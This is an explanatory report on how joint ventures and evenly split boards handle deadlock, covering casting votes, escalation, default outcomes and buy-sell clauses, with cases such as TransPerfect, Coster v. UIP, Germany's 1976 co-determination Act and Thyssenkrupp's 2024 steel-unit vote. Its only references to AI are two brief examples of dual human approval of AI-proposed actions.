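# Deadlock-breaking devices in joint ventures and evenly split boards, and their use among people who approve AI decisions

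## Shared vetoes, tied boards and deadlock

A joint venture is a business that two or more independent parties, usually companies, run together while remaining separate in everything else. They do this to share costs and risks, combine know-how, or enter a market that one of them already knows. When two parties hold equal power in the venture, each has a veto because it can block a decision by withholding consent. This mutual veto can lead to deadlock, a disagreement that the ordinary voting rule cannot settle and that persists after the parties have tried to agree. Deadlock can also arise outside business, for instance when two officials must both approve an action that an AI system proposes.

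### Owners, directors and reserved matters

Scherer (2018), in *Deadlock Provisions in Equity Joint Venture Agreements*, distinguishes two legal forms of joint venture. In a contractual joint venture, the partners sign an agreement and can each keep their assets. In an equity joint venture, they own shares in a separate company, which runs the business and limits their liability. A 50:50 company is an equity joint venture in which two partners each own half the shares.

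Such a company makes decisions on at least two levels. The owners, as shareholders, set its long-term goals, admit new owners and appoint the directors. The board usually decides on budgets, plans and large investments, and leaves the daily business to managers. Owners may vote in their own interest, but directors have to put the company first. That distinction is harder to maintain in a joint venture, because each owner picks its own directors and the owners may be rivals elsewhere. *A Theory of Corporate Joint Ventures*, an article in the California Law Review, treats this conflict of loyalties as the fundamental legal problem of such companies.

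In Scherer's model contract for a German company with one German and one South African owner, each owner proposes three of the six supervisory board members and one of the two managing directors. Each can have its own nominees replaced at any time. If the board members vote as their owners wish, every dispute between the owners produces a 3–3 tie, and a motion that needs a majority fails.

An evenly split board therefore gives each side the same veto as an equal shareholding, and can do so even when the shares are unequal. The American brewer MillerCoors divided its economic rights 58:42 but its votes 50:50, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2020), a review by Ankura, a consultancy that advises companies on joint ventures. Competition authorities also treat equal votes and evenly split boards alike when they decide who controls a company. In its merger guidance, the European Commission (2008)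 finds joint control where two parents share the votes equally or appoint equal numbers to the decision-making bodies, provided nobody has a casting vote (an extra vote that counts only when the ordinary votes are tied). It treats the possibility of deadlock as the mark of joint control, even if nobody ever uses a veto. In the International Competition Network's *MWG Survey Report Joint Ventures* (2022), about 70% of jurisdictions likewise tie joint control to voting and veto rights.

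The Commission contrasts joint control, where each side has a veto, with the position of a shareholder who owns 50% while several others divide the rest. That shareholder can block every strategic decision but can't impose one, and nobody else in the company has the same power to block.

Few contracts require joint consent for everything. A decision that needs every party's consent, under the contract or a statute, is a reserved matter. Scherer lists typical ones, including the business plan, the annual budget, the use of profits, the appointment of managing directors, mergers and winding-up. The Commission treats vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments or senior managers as typically conferring joint control, and a veto confined to changes in the company's articles of association, its capital or its liquidation as only protecting a minority investor's money.

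In the 50:50 agreements that Ankura reviewed, the owners share vetoes over a wide range of decisions. Every agreement requires both owners to approve an amendment, and 87% expressly require both to approve a new partner. Owners with 40% to 49% are less likely to have a veto over plans and budgets, so an owner who goes from 49% to 50% gains considerable power, but the risk of deadlock also rises.

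### Why parties choose equality

According to Ankura, most companies would rather hold the majority, but they often settle for equal ownership when their contributions are roughly equal and neither side will give up control. Local rules may also require a domestic partner to hold at least half, or neither parent may want the venture's debts and revenues in its own consolidated accounts. Some partners also want the business to be independent of both of them.

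Equal ventures have a better record than their reputation suggests. Ankura found that, among the 600 largest joint ventures formed since 1990, 50:50 was the most common ownership structure and equal ventures lasted longer on average than unequal ones. Ankura also cites Joel Bleeke and David Ernst's 1991 analysis of 49 cross-border ventures, in which equal ventures met their partners' objectives more often than unequal two-party ventures did. These findings don't prove that equal ownership causes success, because well-matched partners may be more likely to choose it, and a venture may last because its owners cannot agree on how to leave.

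Companies still fear gridlock most. They also worry that the venture's managers will in practice become a third partner, playing the owners off against each other to pursue their own growth plans.

### When a disagreement becomes a deadlock

Most disagreements between partners end in a compromise or in one side dropping the point, so a contract that attaches consequences to deadlock has to define when a disagreement becomes one. Scherer's sample clauses do this in several ways. One requires a tie on the same matter at two successive meetings. Another excludes disputes worth less than €500,000 unless they are "substantial, structural and beyond the day-to-day matters", though the partners could also disagree about whether a dispute fits that description. A third lets either partner designate a matter as important by written notice, setting out its position and any proposals for a solution,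 so that the other knows what is at stake before the discussion.

In *Chu v Lau* (2020), a Privy Council case from the British Virgin Islands, a dispute over one loan led to an order to wind up a holding company, which means closing it and distributing what is left. Lau and Chu were equal shareholders and the only two directors, so each could block the other both as a shareholder and as a director. They disagreed about whether a second company should repay money that a subsidiary had lent it. Their relationship deteriorated, and Lau asked the court to wind up the holding company. The Privy Council, the territory's final court of appeal, restored the winding-up order. It found both a breakdown of trust and "functional deadlock", either of which would typically justify winding up, according to the law firm Mourant's *Deadlock Revisited in Chu v Lau*.

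Without a quorum, the minimum attendance that makes a meeting valid, no vote takes place, so there is no tie to break. Where each side's presence is necessary for a quorum, either side can veto decisions by staying away, without having to argue its case, and Scherer regards such boycotts as the most serious form of blockage. Many contracts define deadlock to include them. Kaye Trueba, Sánchez and Santillán (2025), in their chapter on Mexico in the practitioners' guide *Joint Ventures 2025*, count repeated failure to reach a quorum as deadlock. The drawback is that a partner can then start the deadlock procedure by not turning up. Scherer usually prefers a rule that a second meeting with the same agenda is valid whoever attends, which gives the absent partner a strong reason to come back. Many partners refuse such a rule because whoever attends could then pass anything alone.

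A partner can also create a deadlock on purpose. If deadlock gives a partner the right to force a sale, a richer partner can vote no on a matter it cares little about and use the procedure to buy out a poorer one. Scherer recommends limiting the matters that count as deadlock partly for this reason. Courts also screen deadlocks, though only roughly. The Delaware Code's § 273, *Dissolution of joint venture corporation having 2 stockholders* (2025), covers companies with two 50% owners who cannot agree on whether to discontinue the venture. In a 1988 decision the Delaware court looked for "a genuine inability to agree" and accepted any competent evidence, according to *Section 273 Dissolution*, a blog post by the law firm Fox Rothschild. This tests whether the owners really disagree about ending the venture, but does little to expose the motive of an owner who sincerely wants out and has provoked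 a dispute to get there. The court can also refuse to dissolve a company, as it did with two joint venture corporations in August 2025, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Explains Nuances of § 273 Dissolution Requirements* (2025).

### The devices, and how often contracts contain them

Bakar, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Ventures 2025*, write in their chapter on the United States that there is no single approach to deadlock and that partners negotiate the terms hard. Most of the terms belong to one of these families:

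- A default outcome is what happens if nobody ever breaks the tie, such as last year's budget staying in force.
- A casting vote, usually the chair's, lets one person decide when the ordinary votes are equal.
- An escalation ladder passes the dispute through a fixed series of steps, each with a time limit, to more senior people or to stronger procedures.
- Mediation consists of talks run by a neutral person who cannot impose a result.
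- An independent tiebreaker is a person or panel belonging to neither side, for example an arbitrator or a technical expert, whose vote or ruling settles the matter.
- A shotgun clause lets one owner name a price at which the other must either buy or sell.

Ankura's 2020 review counted deadlock-breaking terms in 30 agreements for 50:50 ventures. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one agreement can contain several of these terms. The numbers of agreements can be calculated from the percentages.

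| Term in the agreement | Share | Agreements out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal escalation | 80% | 24 |
| Binding arbitration | 57% | 17 |
| Tailored mechanisms, including budget carry-over | 43% | 13 |
| Budget carry-over | 30% | 9 |
| Exit or termination after sustained deadlock | 27% | 8 |
| Mediation | 17% | 5 |

The tailored mechanisms include budget carry-over, investments that one partner may make alone at its own risk, and changes to the voting rules after certain events. Nine of the 13 agreements in that group have the budget rule, so only about four rely solely on something more inventive. Only one of the 30 provides for final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal unchanged. Equal ventures are also no more likely than unequal ones to allow exit on deadlock. In Ankura's database, 28% of the unequal two-party agreements allow it, although a majority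 owner needs such an exit much less.

These figures come from a small sample, and Ankura, the adviser that produced them, sells help with drafting the terms it finds missing. Even if the 30 agreements were a random sample, the true share behind the 27% figure for exit could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 14% to 44%. The review counts clauses but doesn't measure how often partners invoked them or whether they worked.

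Later studies from the same firm use larger samples and have similar findings. Ankura's *Joint Venture Exits* (2022) reports that 25% of joint venture agreements include partner dispute as an exit trigger. Its *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements* (2022), which covers 81 ventures, calls buy-sell provisions, which include shotgun clauses, "particularly rare". *Misalignment Management in JVs* (2022) examines dispute terms in 137 agreements, and the firm's notice *Managing Misalignment in Joint Ventures* (2022), which covers more than 100 agreements, reports that most use boilerplate language. These samples cover joint ventures in general, so the 2020 review is more direct evidence on equal ones.

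Drug-development contracts look quite different. Bartkus's *Dispute Resolution Provisions in Life Sciences Agreements* reviews 15 collaborations that companies filed with the US securities regulator in the first seven months of 2020. In each, a joint steering committee decides by consensus, with one vote per party, and refers ties to the parties' executives. If the executives cannot agree either, most of the agreements let one party make the final decision on specified kinds of dispute. In most, each party has final authority over some subjects, reflecting what it contributes. Three agreements send certain questions to an expert, and one requires mediation before arbitration. Remaining disputes go to arbitration in 11 agreements and to litigation in the other four.

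### Four questions to ask of any device

Deadlock-breaking devices differ in how reliably they end a tie. A casting vote always produces a decision, while mediation may or may not produce an agreement. A shotgun clause ends the tie by ending the partnership. In *When Partners Can Punt Disputes to a Third Party* (2023), Ankura finds that outside experts work best on discrete factual matters with clear standards, and poorly or not at all on matters as subjective as whether a venture should expand.

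Speed matters because a device that is sure to produce a result may still produce it too late. Ankura warns that standard dispute terms may be too cumbersome for the disputes partners are most likely to have, which are over budgets, capital planning and the choice of top managers. In the first stage of escalation in Scherer's model, the managing directors have 14 days before either of them may take a dispute to the supervisory board.

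A deadlock-breaking device can give one party control if that party can get its way in every tied decision or choose who will decide it. Appointment rules therefore matter as much as votes. The FTC, the American competition authority, has considered a five-seat board on which two shareholders each name two directors and must agree on the fifth, so neither can install a friendly tiebreaker alone. A rule that looks even-handed can also favor the party with more money. Bakar and colleagues warn that a buy-sell clause may be unfair when one side cannot afford to buy.

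A tie-breaking rule affects negotiations before any deadlock, since a side that expects to win the tie has less reason to give ground. The side with the casting vote may, however, have reasons to avoid using it. According to Lenz & Staehelin's *Secretariat of Swiss Competition Commission advises on changes in shareholder structure* (2019), Swiss officials accept that control may still be joint where the majority owner has a casting vote but is unlikely to use it. A long escalation process may deter that owner, as may the minority's right to sell its shares on terms that would hurt the majority. Exit clauses also affect bargaining. Ankura reports that most joint venture exits are negotiated and do not follow the contract mechanically, but the contract sets the starting point for the talks.

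## What happens when nothing breaks the tie

Even a contract with no tie-breaking device has a default outcome, because something happens if the parties never agree. The contract may name that outcome, or the voting rule or a statute may determine it. Parties negotiate with the default in mind, so it also affects disputes that they settle.

### Three kinds of default

Under the simplest rule, a motion that needs a majority and gets only half the votes fails, so the company doesn't buy the competitor or open the new office. The EU AI Act's two-person rule for certain biometric systems works the same way, since nobody may act on a match until two people have confirmed it. This default favors whoever likes things as they are. It becomes dangerous when a business needs a new decision to keep operating, for example when last year's budget has expired and nobody has authority to spend until a new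 one passes.

Carry-over terms, such as the budget clauses in Ankura's review, avoid that problem by keeping the old arrangement in force. Similarly, directors whose terms have expired usually stay in office until the owners elect successors.

A contract can also let an action proceed unless someone objects. If one objection is enough to stop it, each side keeps its veto and loses only the ability to block an action by staying silent or staying away. If both sides must object, whoever proposes the action wins every disagreement, so a party that always makes the proposals has sole control even though the votes are equal.

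An example shows how much the choice of default matters. Owners A and B must agree on a budget, and last year's was €10 million. A proposes €12 million, which would pay for a new plant and earn A €5 million and B €3 million. Repeating last year's budget would earn A €2 million and B €4 million. If work stops altogether, A loses €4 million because its other factories depend on the venture, and B loses €1 million.

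If last year's budget carries over, B earns €1 million more by refusing A's plan than by accepting it, although the two owners together earn €2 million less. A can get B's consent only by paying for it. If the owners split the gain from a deal equally, a common assumption in bargaining theory, A pays B €2 million. The table gives the same calculation for all three defaults, in millions of euros.

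| Default | A and B without a deal | A's payment to B | A and B with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget, work stops | −4 and −1 | 2.5 | 2.5 and 5.5 |
| Last year's budget carries over | 2 and 4 | 2 | 3 and 5 |
| A's budget goes ahead | 5 and 3 | 0 | 5 and 3 |

The venture builds the plant in every case, and the default determines how the owners share the proceeds. B does best when the default is a complete stop, because a stop would cost both owners money but would cost A more. Payments like these aren't always possible, and between public officials they would be bribes. Without them, the side that prefers the default gets it.

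### A commission built to tie

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces civil campaign finance law, has six members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The commission needs at least four votes to make policy or take enforcement action, as Garrett (2023) explains in *Federal Election Commission*, a briefing for Congress. If the members split 3–3 along party lines, a proposal fails. The four-vote rule stops either party from using the agency against its opponents, but it also lets three members block a case on their own.

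In *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, Greenwood (2026) reports that critics have long called the Federal Election Commission ineffective because it so often deadlocks along party lines. In The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*, the former Republican commissioner Caroline Hunter attributes the stalemates to the commission's bipartisan structure. The Democrat Ellen Weintraub and another former Republican commissioner, Trevor Potter, criticized some Republicans for having little interest in applying the law to candidates of either party. Both explanations can be true. Equal votes don't give equal power when one group usually wants action and the other is content with none, because a tie then favors the second group each time.

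Since spring 2025 the commission has had too few members to hold a vote. It lost its quorum through resignations and President Trump's firing of Weintraub, and by December 2026 only two members remained, both Democrats. Without a quorum the commission can't hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law, according to Garrett (2025), though the law remains in effect and staff continue routine work. Greenwood reports a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters. Roughly a third of them are approaching the five-year limit, after which the commission can no longer seek civil penalties.

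The commission's chair, Shana Broussard, wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026) that six members would be best, "but we'll take four." *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that a Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees in a party-line vote on December 1, 2026. The full Senate expected to vote on them on December 7. If it confirms them, the commission will have two members from each party. Enforcement will still need four votes, so any one member will be able to block it.

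### When fear of deadlock causes deadlock

The FEC's members deadlock because they disagree about the case in front of them. Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino (2020) show in *Deadlock on the Board* that a board can also deadlock over a change that every director considers an improvement. They attribute this to directors' worries about future votes.

In the model, a board of more than two directors votes at two dates. Each time, it chooses between the policy in place, which could be a chief executive, and one alternative, which needs more than half the votes to win. Every policy has a quality *v* between 0 and 1, which all directors value. A policy may also be of a type that a particular director favors, which gives that director an extra private benefit *b*. The next alternative will be a given director's favorite type with probability *p*, and directors give the second date a weight of δ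 relative to the first. The board is "diverse", which here means that no majority of directors shares a favorite type.

The second vote is easy to predict. Most directors have no private stake in either option and nothing further to plan for, so the policy of higher quality wins. At the first vote, each director can therefore work out that a personal favorite, if one turns up later, will succeed only if it is better than the policy then in place. Choosing a good policy now makes that less likely. For a director with no private stake in today's options, a policy of quality *v* is worth

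*v* + δ[(1 + *v*²)/2 + (1 − *v*)*pb*]

The first term is the quality the director enjoys today. Inside the brackets, (1 + *v*²)/2 is the expected quality at the second date, and (1 − *v*)*pb* is the expected private benefit from getting a favorite through. A higher *v* raises the first two and lowers the third. If the current policy has quality *v*₀ and the alternative has a higher quality *v*₁, the board keeps the worse policy whenever

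*pb* ≥ 1/δ + (*v*₀ + *v*₁)/2

In one example, three directors have different favorites, and neither policy under consideration is anyone's favorite. The current policy has quality 0.2 and the alternative 0.6, *p* is 0.3, and the two dates count equally, so δ is 1. If the private benefit is 5, keeping the current policy is worth 1.92 to each director and replacing it is worth 1.88, so all three vote to keep a policy they all think is worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Donaldson and colleagues write that "the fear of deadlock begets deadlock". If the private benefit is 4, keeping the policy is worth 1.68 and replacing it is worth 1.76, so the directors vote unanimously to replace it.

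When the same inequality holds, the board will also replace a good policy with a worse one, because the worse one will be easier to remove. Donaldson and colleagues illustrate the motive with Uber's search for a chief executive in 2017. The eight directors struggled to find a majority for any candidate. Some argued that Travis Kalanick, a director and the former chief executive, would prefer a weak successor because that would improve his chances of returning to the job.

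Deadlock requires a very large private benefit. With *N* directors, *p* cannot exceed 1/*N*, so if both dates count equally, *b* must be more than *N* times the quality of the best possible policy. A founder who wants the top job back might care that much, but a director with an ordinary difference of opinion probably wouldn't. The required benefit is smaller when the future counts for more. In the example, raising δ from 1 to 5 cuts it from about 4.7 to 2.

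The paper concludes that long terms of office can make deadlock worse. If directors put little enough weight on the future (δ below 1/*pb*), a diverse board always chooses the better policy. The paper also finds that shareholders can gain by giving sitting directors some say in who joins the board, since directors who expect to be in a majority later have less reason to block good policies now. Both findings suggest that deadlock is a serious risk for two equal owners whose venture has no end date, because they have a long future together and neither expects ever to have a majority.

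The model doesn't fully describe a 50:50 company, because its boards decide by majority and nobody has a veto. Donaldson and colleagues contrast it with a 2016 model by Dziuda and Loeper, in which every voter has a veto and the existing policy stays if they disagree. They refuse changes that would help in the short term, because they want their preferred policy to be the default in later votes. Two equal owners are closer to this position. For example, an owner may reject a sensible one-year budget increase because the higher figure would carry over to the following year.

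### Leaving out the exit

The economists Comino, Nicolò and Tedeschi argue that leaving out an exit clause can strengthen the partners' commitment, although an easy way out ought to help if a long future together encourages blocking. Without an exit clause, a partner who wants to leave has to negotiate or go to court, and the business may lose value in the meantime. Each partner knows that the other faces the same costs, which makes it safer to invest in things that would be worth little outside the venture.

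Suppose one partner can spend €3 million on training that will bring it €5 million if the venture survives and nothing if the other partner leaves. The spending pays off on average only if the chance of survival is above 60%. The partner won't invest if a cheap exit leaves that chance at 50%, but will if a costly exit raises it to 80%, because the training then returns €4 million on average.

This argument and the one in *Deadlock on the Board* concern different kinds of behavior. Being tied together can improve what each partner does alone, such as investing, but make shared decisions harder to reach. Leaving out the exit should therefore suit partners who contribute a lot separately and need few joint approvals. Most of the equal ventures in Ankura's review have no exit clause for deadlock. The partners may have deliberately chosen to commit, or they may equally have wanted to avoid discussing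 a break-up while negotiating the deal.

### TransPerfect

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded the translation company TransPerfect in 1992. Elting later held 50 of its 100 shares, Shawe held 49, and Shawe's mother, Shirley, held one. This split let the company present itself as majority women-owned, but Shawe treated his mother's share as his own. The founders were joint chief executives and the only directors. The bylaws provided for a third director, but nobody ever filled the seat. The founders also never signed a buy-sell agreement.

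The company's revenue rose from $199 million in 2008 to $471 million in 2014, when it made $79.8 million in net income and had no debt, according to Chancellor Bouchard's opinion in *In re Shawe & Elting LLC* (2015). But by late 2012 the founders were practicing what Shawe called "mutual hostaging", each holding up things the other wanted in order to get something in return.

In October 2012 Elting questioned Shawe's plan to open a small office in Montpellier, France. Shawe threatened to freeze the company's accounts and shut it down over what he called a $20,000 decision, and Elting gave in. The following month Elting wanted the company to pay its owners $10 million, and Shawe refused. After they quarreled over an acquisition, she threatened to stop paying the company's lawyers in a patent case and gave him two minutes to agree to a payment. The next day Shawe told the company's accountant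 to move some money to a separate company the two of them owned.

According to Shawe, Elting then began to insist that both of them approve even routine decisions, which gave each of them many more decisions to block. In 2013 he held up raises and a new hire in her divisions to make her drop the requirement, and wrote that he would "create constant pain" until she did. That August they signed a one-page compromise, which both promptly disregarded. It said that each would run their own divisions without the other's approval and that the company would make quarterly payments to its owners.

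In most of these disputes, a tie meant that the proposal failed. The company was growing and needed new approvals every week, so either founder could damage it by withholding consent, and the one more willing to harm the business had the stronger position. Elting had raised the idea of a buyout in 2011 and asked for a buy-sell agreement in 2012 and 2013, but she couldn't get one without Shawe's consent.

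### The court's three options

In May 2014 Elting asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian, who would exercise powers over TransPerfect under the court's supervision and sell the company. She couldn't use the Delaware statute for companies with two 50% owners because Shirley Shawe held one share, which made her a third owner.

She relied on section 226 of Delaware's corporation law instead. It allows the court to appoint a custodian if directors' terms have run out and the owners are too divided to elect replacements. The court may also appoint one if a split between directors threatens the business with irreparable injury and the owners can't end it. The TransPerfect owners formally agreed that they couldn't elect directors, which met the first condition without proof of harm. Bouchard found that Elting had met the second as well. Staff were leaving, clients were worried,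 and the company had made no acquisitions since 2013, although acquisitions had generally brought in 16.5% to 20% of its annual revenue.

The court can refuse to help an owner who deliberately created the deadlock. In an earlier case a judge denied relief because one of two directors had "sought to create a deadlock" by refusing to consider any other business, according to *Chancery Appoints Custodian to Break Deadlock of Profitable Corporation* (2015). Bouchard distinguished that case from TransPerfect.

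After a six-day trial, Bouchard appointed a custodian to mediate, and when the talks failed he considered three remedies. The court could do nothing and leave Elting to sell her half to an outsider, but Shawe's conduct made it unlikely anybody would pay a fair price to become his partner. It could give a custodian a tie-breaking vote, but both founders were fairly young, so the court might have had to supervise the company for decades. Or it could order the sale of the whole company as a going concern. Bouchard called this remedy unusual and said courts should use it only as a last resort, but he ordered it in August 2015. The custodian also served as a third director until the sale, according to a later opinion of the Delaware Court of Chancery. In July 2016 the court approved a "modified auction" in which each founder could look for investors to join a bid.

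### The appeal and the critics

Shawe and his mother appealed, and in February 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the order by four votes to one. Section 226 requires a custodian to continue the business and not to liquidate it, "except when the Court shall otherwise order". Justice Seitz, writing for the majority in *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), held that Shawe had argued too late that the section barred a sale, and that in any case its wording gave the court power to order one. He added that a permanent tie-breaker would have been expensive and intrusive, while selling the company whole would protect its employees and its price.

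Justice Valihura dissented. She argued that shares are personal property, and that where Delaware law allows anyone to take them from an unwilling owner, as in a merger, the statute is explicit. Section 226 is not, and the parties couldn't cite an earlier case in which a court had used it to order a sale over an owner's objection. She would have had the court try milder remedies first. The majority accepted that the owners in its earlier examples had eventually agreed to a sale, but thought this unsurprising because the alternative was usually to break up a healthy company and sell the pieces.

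Samaha (2018), in a Maryland Law Review note also titled *Shawe v. Elting*, criticizes the finding of irreparable injury and the choice of remedy. In the earlier cases she examines, deadlock threatened a company's solvency or revenue, whereas TransPerfect reported record revenue of $546 million for 2016. She warns that a looser standard will encourage directors who want to leave to go to court before trying to settle. She adds that earlier custodians had much narrower powers. In *Giuricich v. Emtrol* (1982), the custodian could act only when the directors failed to agree unanimously. In *Miller v. Miller* (2009), two brothers who each owned half of a youth-camp business had gone more than five years without electing directors. The court gave their custodian a two-year term and the power to break important deadlocks, but not to sell the company's land.

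A company can grow for years while it loses good staff and passes up acquisitions, so the revenue figures don't prove that the feud was harmless. The owners' agreement that they couldn't elect directors was also enough on its own to justify a custodian. Samaha's objection to the remedy is stronger, because the court never tried a fixed term like the one in *Miller*, which would have eased much of the worry about decades of supervision. A fixed term might still have failed, since Shawe had secretly gained access to thousands of Elting's emails with her lawyers, and a custodian with a deciding vote would have left the two of them running the company together.

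Elting had wanted the company sold and Shawe had fought it, but Shawe won the sale process, which ran from March to November 2017. The Court of Chancery approved his purchase of Elting's shares the following February, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018). The state's highest court affirmed the sale over Elting's objections in *Elting v. Shawe* (2018), leaving Shawe in control of the company and Elting out of it. She had first asked for a custodian almost four years earlier.

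### A board that broke its owners' tie

In *Coster v. UIP Companies*, another Delaware case, directors ended a tie between the owners before a court could appoint a custodian. Marion Coster and Steven Schwat each owned half of UIP, a real estate company. When they couldn't agree on new directors, the old ones stayed in office. This favored Schwat, who sat on the board with his allies, while Coster had no seat. Coster asked for a custodian under section 226. The board responded by issuing new shares to Peter Bonnell, a director and long-serving employee, so that he, Coster and Schwat each owned a third of the company. Schwat and Bonnell could now outvote Coster, so she no longer had grounds for a custodian.

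The Court of Chancery at first upheld the share issue because its terms were fair to the company. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a fair price was not enough and told the lower court to examine why the board had acted. The lower court upheld the share issue again, and in 2023 the Supreme Court agreed and set out a test for boards that interfere with an owner's voting power. The directors must show that they faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and that their motives were proper, not selfish or disloyal. They must also show that their response was reasonable in relation to the threat and did not coerce the owners or prevent them from voting effectively.

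UIP's directors passed the test. They had wanted to reward and keep Bonnell, and to carry out a succession plan that Coster's late husband had supported. They also feared that a custodian would endanger contracts that the company's revenue depended on. Under the decision, a board controlled by one equal owner's side can issue new shares that reduce the other owner to a minority, if the directors have a good enough business reason. An owner can guard against this by making the issue of new shares a reserved matter.

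## The casting vote held by one side

UIP's directors broke the tie between its owners by adding a third owner, which gave one side a majority. A casting vote can give one side the same advantage without changing who owns the company.

A chair who is also a director has an ordinary vote, equal to any other director's, in addition to the casting vote, which counts only in a tie. On a board of four, a chair with both votes can turn a 2–2 tie into a 3–2 win. Some chairs have only the casting vote. The US vice president, for example, presides over the Senate but may vote only to break a tie.

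A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto certain decisions however everyone else votes, but not push any through. The holder is often a government that has privatized the company. A casting vote does nearly the reverse, because it lets a chair pass a tied motion, but using it against the motion normally changes nothing, since a tied motion fails anyway.

An owner with a majority stake wins every shareholder vote that requires a simple majority. The holder of a casting vote has to reach a tie first, so the holder's side must turn up and vote together. If a board splits ten against ten, the side with the casting vote wins 11–10. If one of its ten directors abstains, it loses 10–9 and the casting vote is never used.

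### Germany's 1976 Act

German law gives one side a casting vote in most of the country's largest companies. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) applies to companies with more than 2,000 employees, except in coal and steel, where an older law adds a neutral board member instead. Each company's supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. Shareholders and employees each fill half of its 12, 16 or 20 seats, and some of the employees' seats go to trade union representatives.

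Section 27 of the Act sets out how the board elects its chair. In the first ballot a candidate needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, which is 14 on a board of 20, so neither side can elect anyone alone. If nobody gets that many, the shareholders' members alone elect the chair, and the employees' members elect the vice-chair. The employees' members can therefore block a candidate in the first ballot, but they then have no say in who becomes chair. By late 1978 the Act covered 458 companies, and shareholder representatives chaired all of their supervisory boards.

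If a vote is tied, section 29(2) requires the board to vote again on the same subject, and the chair gets a casting vote only if the second ballot is also tied. The vice-chair never has one. The Act sets no waiting period between the two ballots, so members can reconsider before the second but aren't forced to negotiate. Appointing managers takes more steps, but the chair's casting vote ultimately settles that too.

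The employees' side can't avoid the casting vote by staying away, because half the members are enough for a quorum and the shareholders' members can meet and decide without the others. A chair who can't attend may submit the casting vote in writing through another member.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

Nine companies and 29 employers' associations challenged the Act before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, according to the text of the judgment published by Haufe. The government had intended its 1974 draft to give employees equal weight, but parliament changed it considerably before passing it. The challengers argued that the Act still gave employees equal power in substance, or more in some respects, and that it violated the owners' property rights.

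The court upheld the Act. Its reasoning, which a trade union journal printed as *Das Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichtes über die Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen das Mitbestimmungsgesetz* (1979), begins by defining parity as a mutual veto, in which neither side can force a decision through without the consent of at least part of the other. The Act falls short of parity because the side that supplies the chair prevails in a conflict, and the shareholders can always insist on supplying it. The court called their advantage a slight predominance.

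The challengers argued that the casting vote was worth little because the shareholders' members might miss meetings, and because the employees would vote as a bloc while the shareholders split. They also argued that the pressure to reach agreement made the vote practically useless. The court replied that absent members can send in their votes, and that the employees' side is also divided, since it includes workers, senior staff and union officials. It accepted that shareholders might choose not to use their advantage, but held that they would still have it.

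The court also held that a law of this kind respects the owners' property rights, at least if nobody can decide how to use the invested capital against the will of all the shareholders. The shareholders must keep control over the choice of managers, too, and have the right of final decision. The casting vote secures that right inside the supervisory board. The shareholders' meeting still makes the most basic decisions, and by a three-quarters majority it can override the supervisory board's refusal to approve a transaction.

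Kittner (1979), in the same union journal, welcomed the outcome but described the Act as clearly below parity. The unions and the court agreed on this, whereas the employers had claimed that the casting vote gave them no real advantage. The Act gives shareholders what this report calls single-party control of the supervisory board, as long as their members vote together.

### Thyssenkrupp

On May 23, 2024, the supervisory board of Thyssenkrupp, a German industrial group, voted on selling 20% of its steel unit to the Czech billionaire Daniel Kretinsky. The labor representatives, who hold half the seats, voted against the sale, but it passed because the vote of the chair, Siegfried Russwurm, counted twice (Steitz and Burger, 2024, *Thyssenkrupp board approves partial sale of steel unit to billionaire Kretinsky*). The company hoped the sale would lead to a 50:50 joint venture with Kretinsky,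 whose energy business could help lower the unit's electricity costs.

Labor objected more to the terms and speed of the sale than to the buyer. Shop stewards had warned the week before that they might vote no unless they got written assurances about jobs and sites. Jürgen Kerner, the board's deputy chair and a leader of the union IG Metall, said labor welcomed Kretinsky's willingness to invest but saw the sale as a rushed separation of the steel unit from its parent. He promised "fierce opposition". IG Metall also complained that the company hadn't kept it properly informed. Tekin Nasikkol, an employee leader at the steel unit, said the double vote had "buried the last hopes for a fair and democratic co-existence", according to Koehl, in *Thyssenkrupp approves sale of tk Steel stake*.

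Russwurm defended the vote a few days later. In *Thyssenkrupp can't afford delays over future of steel unit, chairman says*, Steitz quotes him as saying that the company had waited too long and needed a solution immediately. Russwurm considered it a chair's duty to make sure the board reaches appropriate decisions, and he didn't rule out using the double vote again.

The conflict soon spread to the steel unit's own boards. In August 2024 its managers said they needed €1.3 billion more than Thyssenkrupp was willing to provide, Daily Sabah reports. Miguel Lopez, Thyssenkrupp's chief executive, found their business plan inadequate. On August 29 thyssenkrupp Steel (2024) announced that three of its executives were leaving and that Sigmar Gabriel, a former German vice-chancellor, had resigned as chair of its supervisory board. Argus Media's *ThyssenKrupp Steel executives leave as tensions rise*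 reports seven departures, including three other supervisory board members. Gabriel said they could no longer act responsibly under the conditions they faced. Fortune (2024) also attributes the departures of Gabriel and the unit's chief executive to clashes with Lopez over the best way forward. The resignations came from a fight over money and strategy rather than directly from the May vote, but both were part of the same dispute over how Thyssenkrupp should part with its steel business.

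The 50:50 venture never came about. Kretinsky negotiated to buy another 30%, according to AIST's *thyssenkrupp Steel Stakeholder Ends Joint Venture Talks* (2025), but Steitz reports that the talks made no measurable progress and that the unions accused him of refusing to engage with them. In September 2025 India's Jindal Steel International made a rival offer for the whole unit. Kienle reports in *Thyssenkrupp Ends Talks With EP Group for Steel Europe* that Kretinsky withdrew the next month and that Thyssenkrupp agreed to take back his 20% for the price he had paid.

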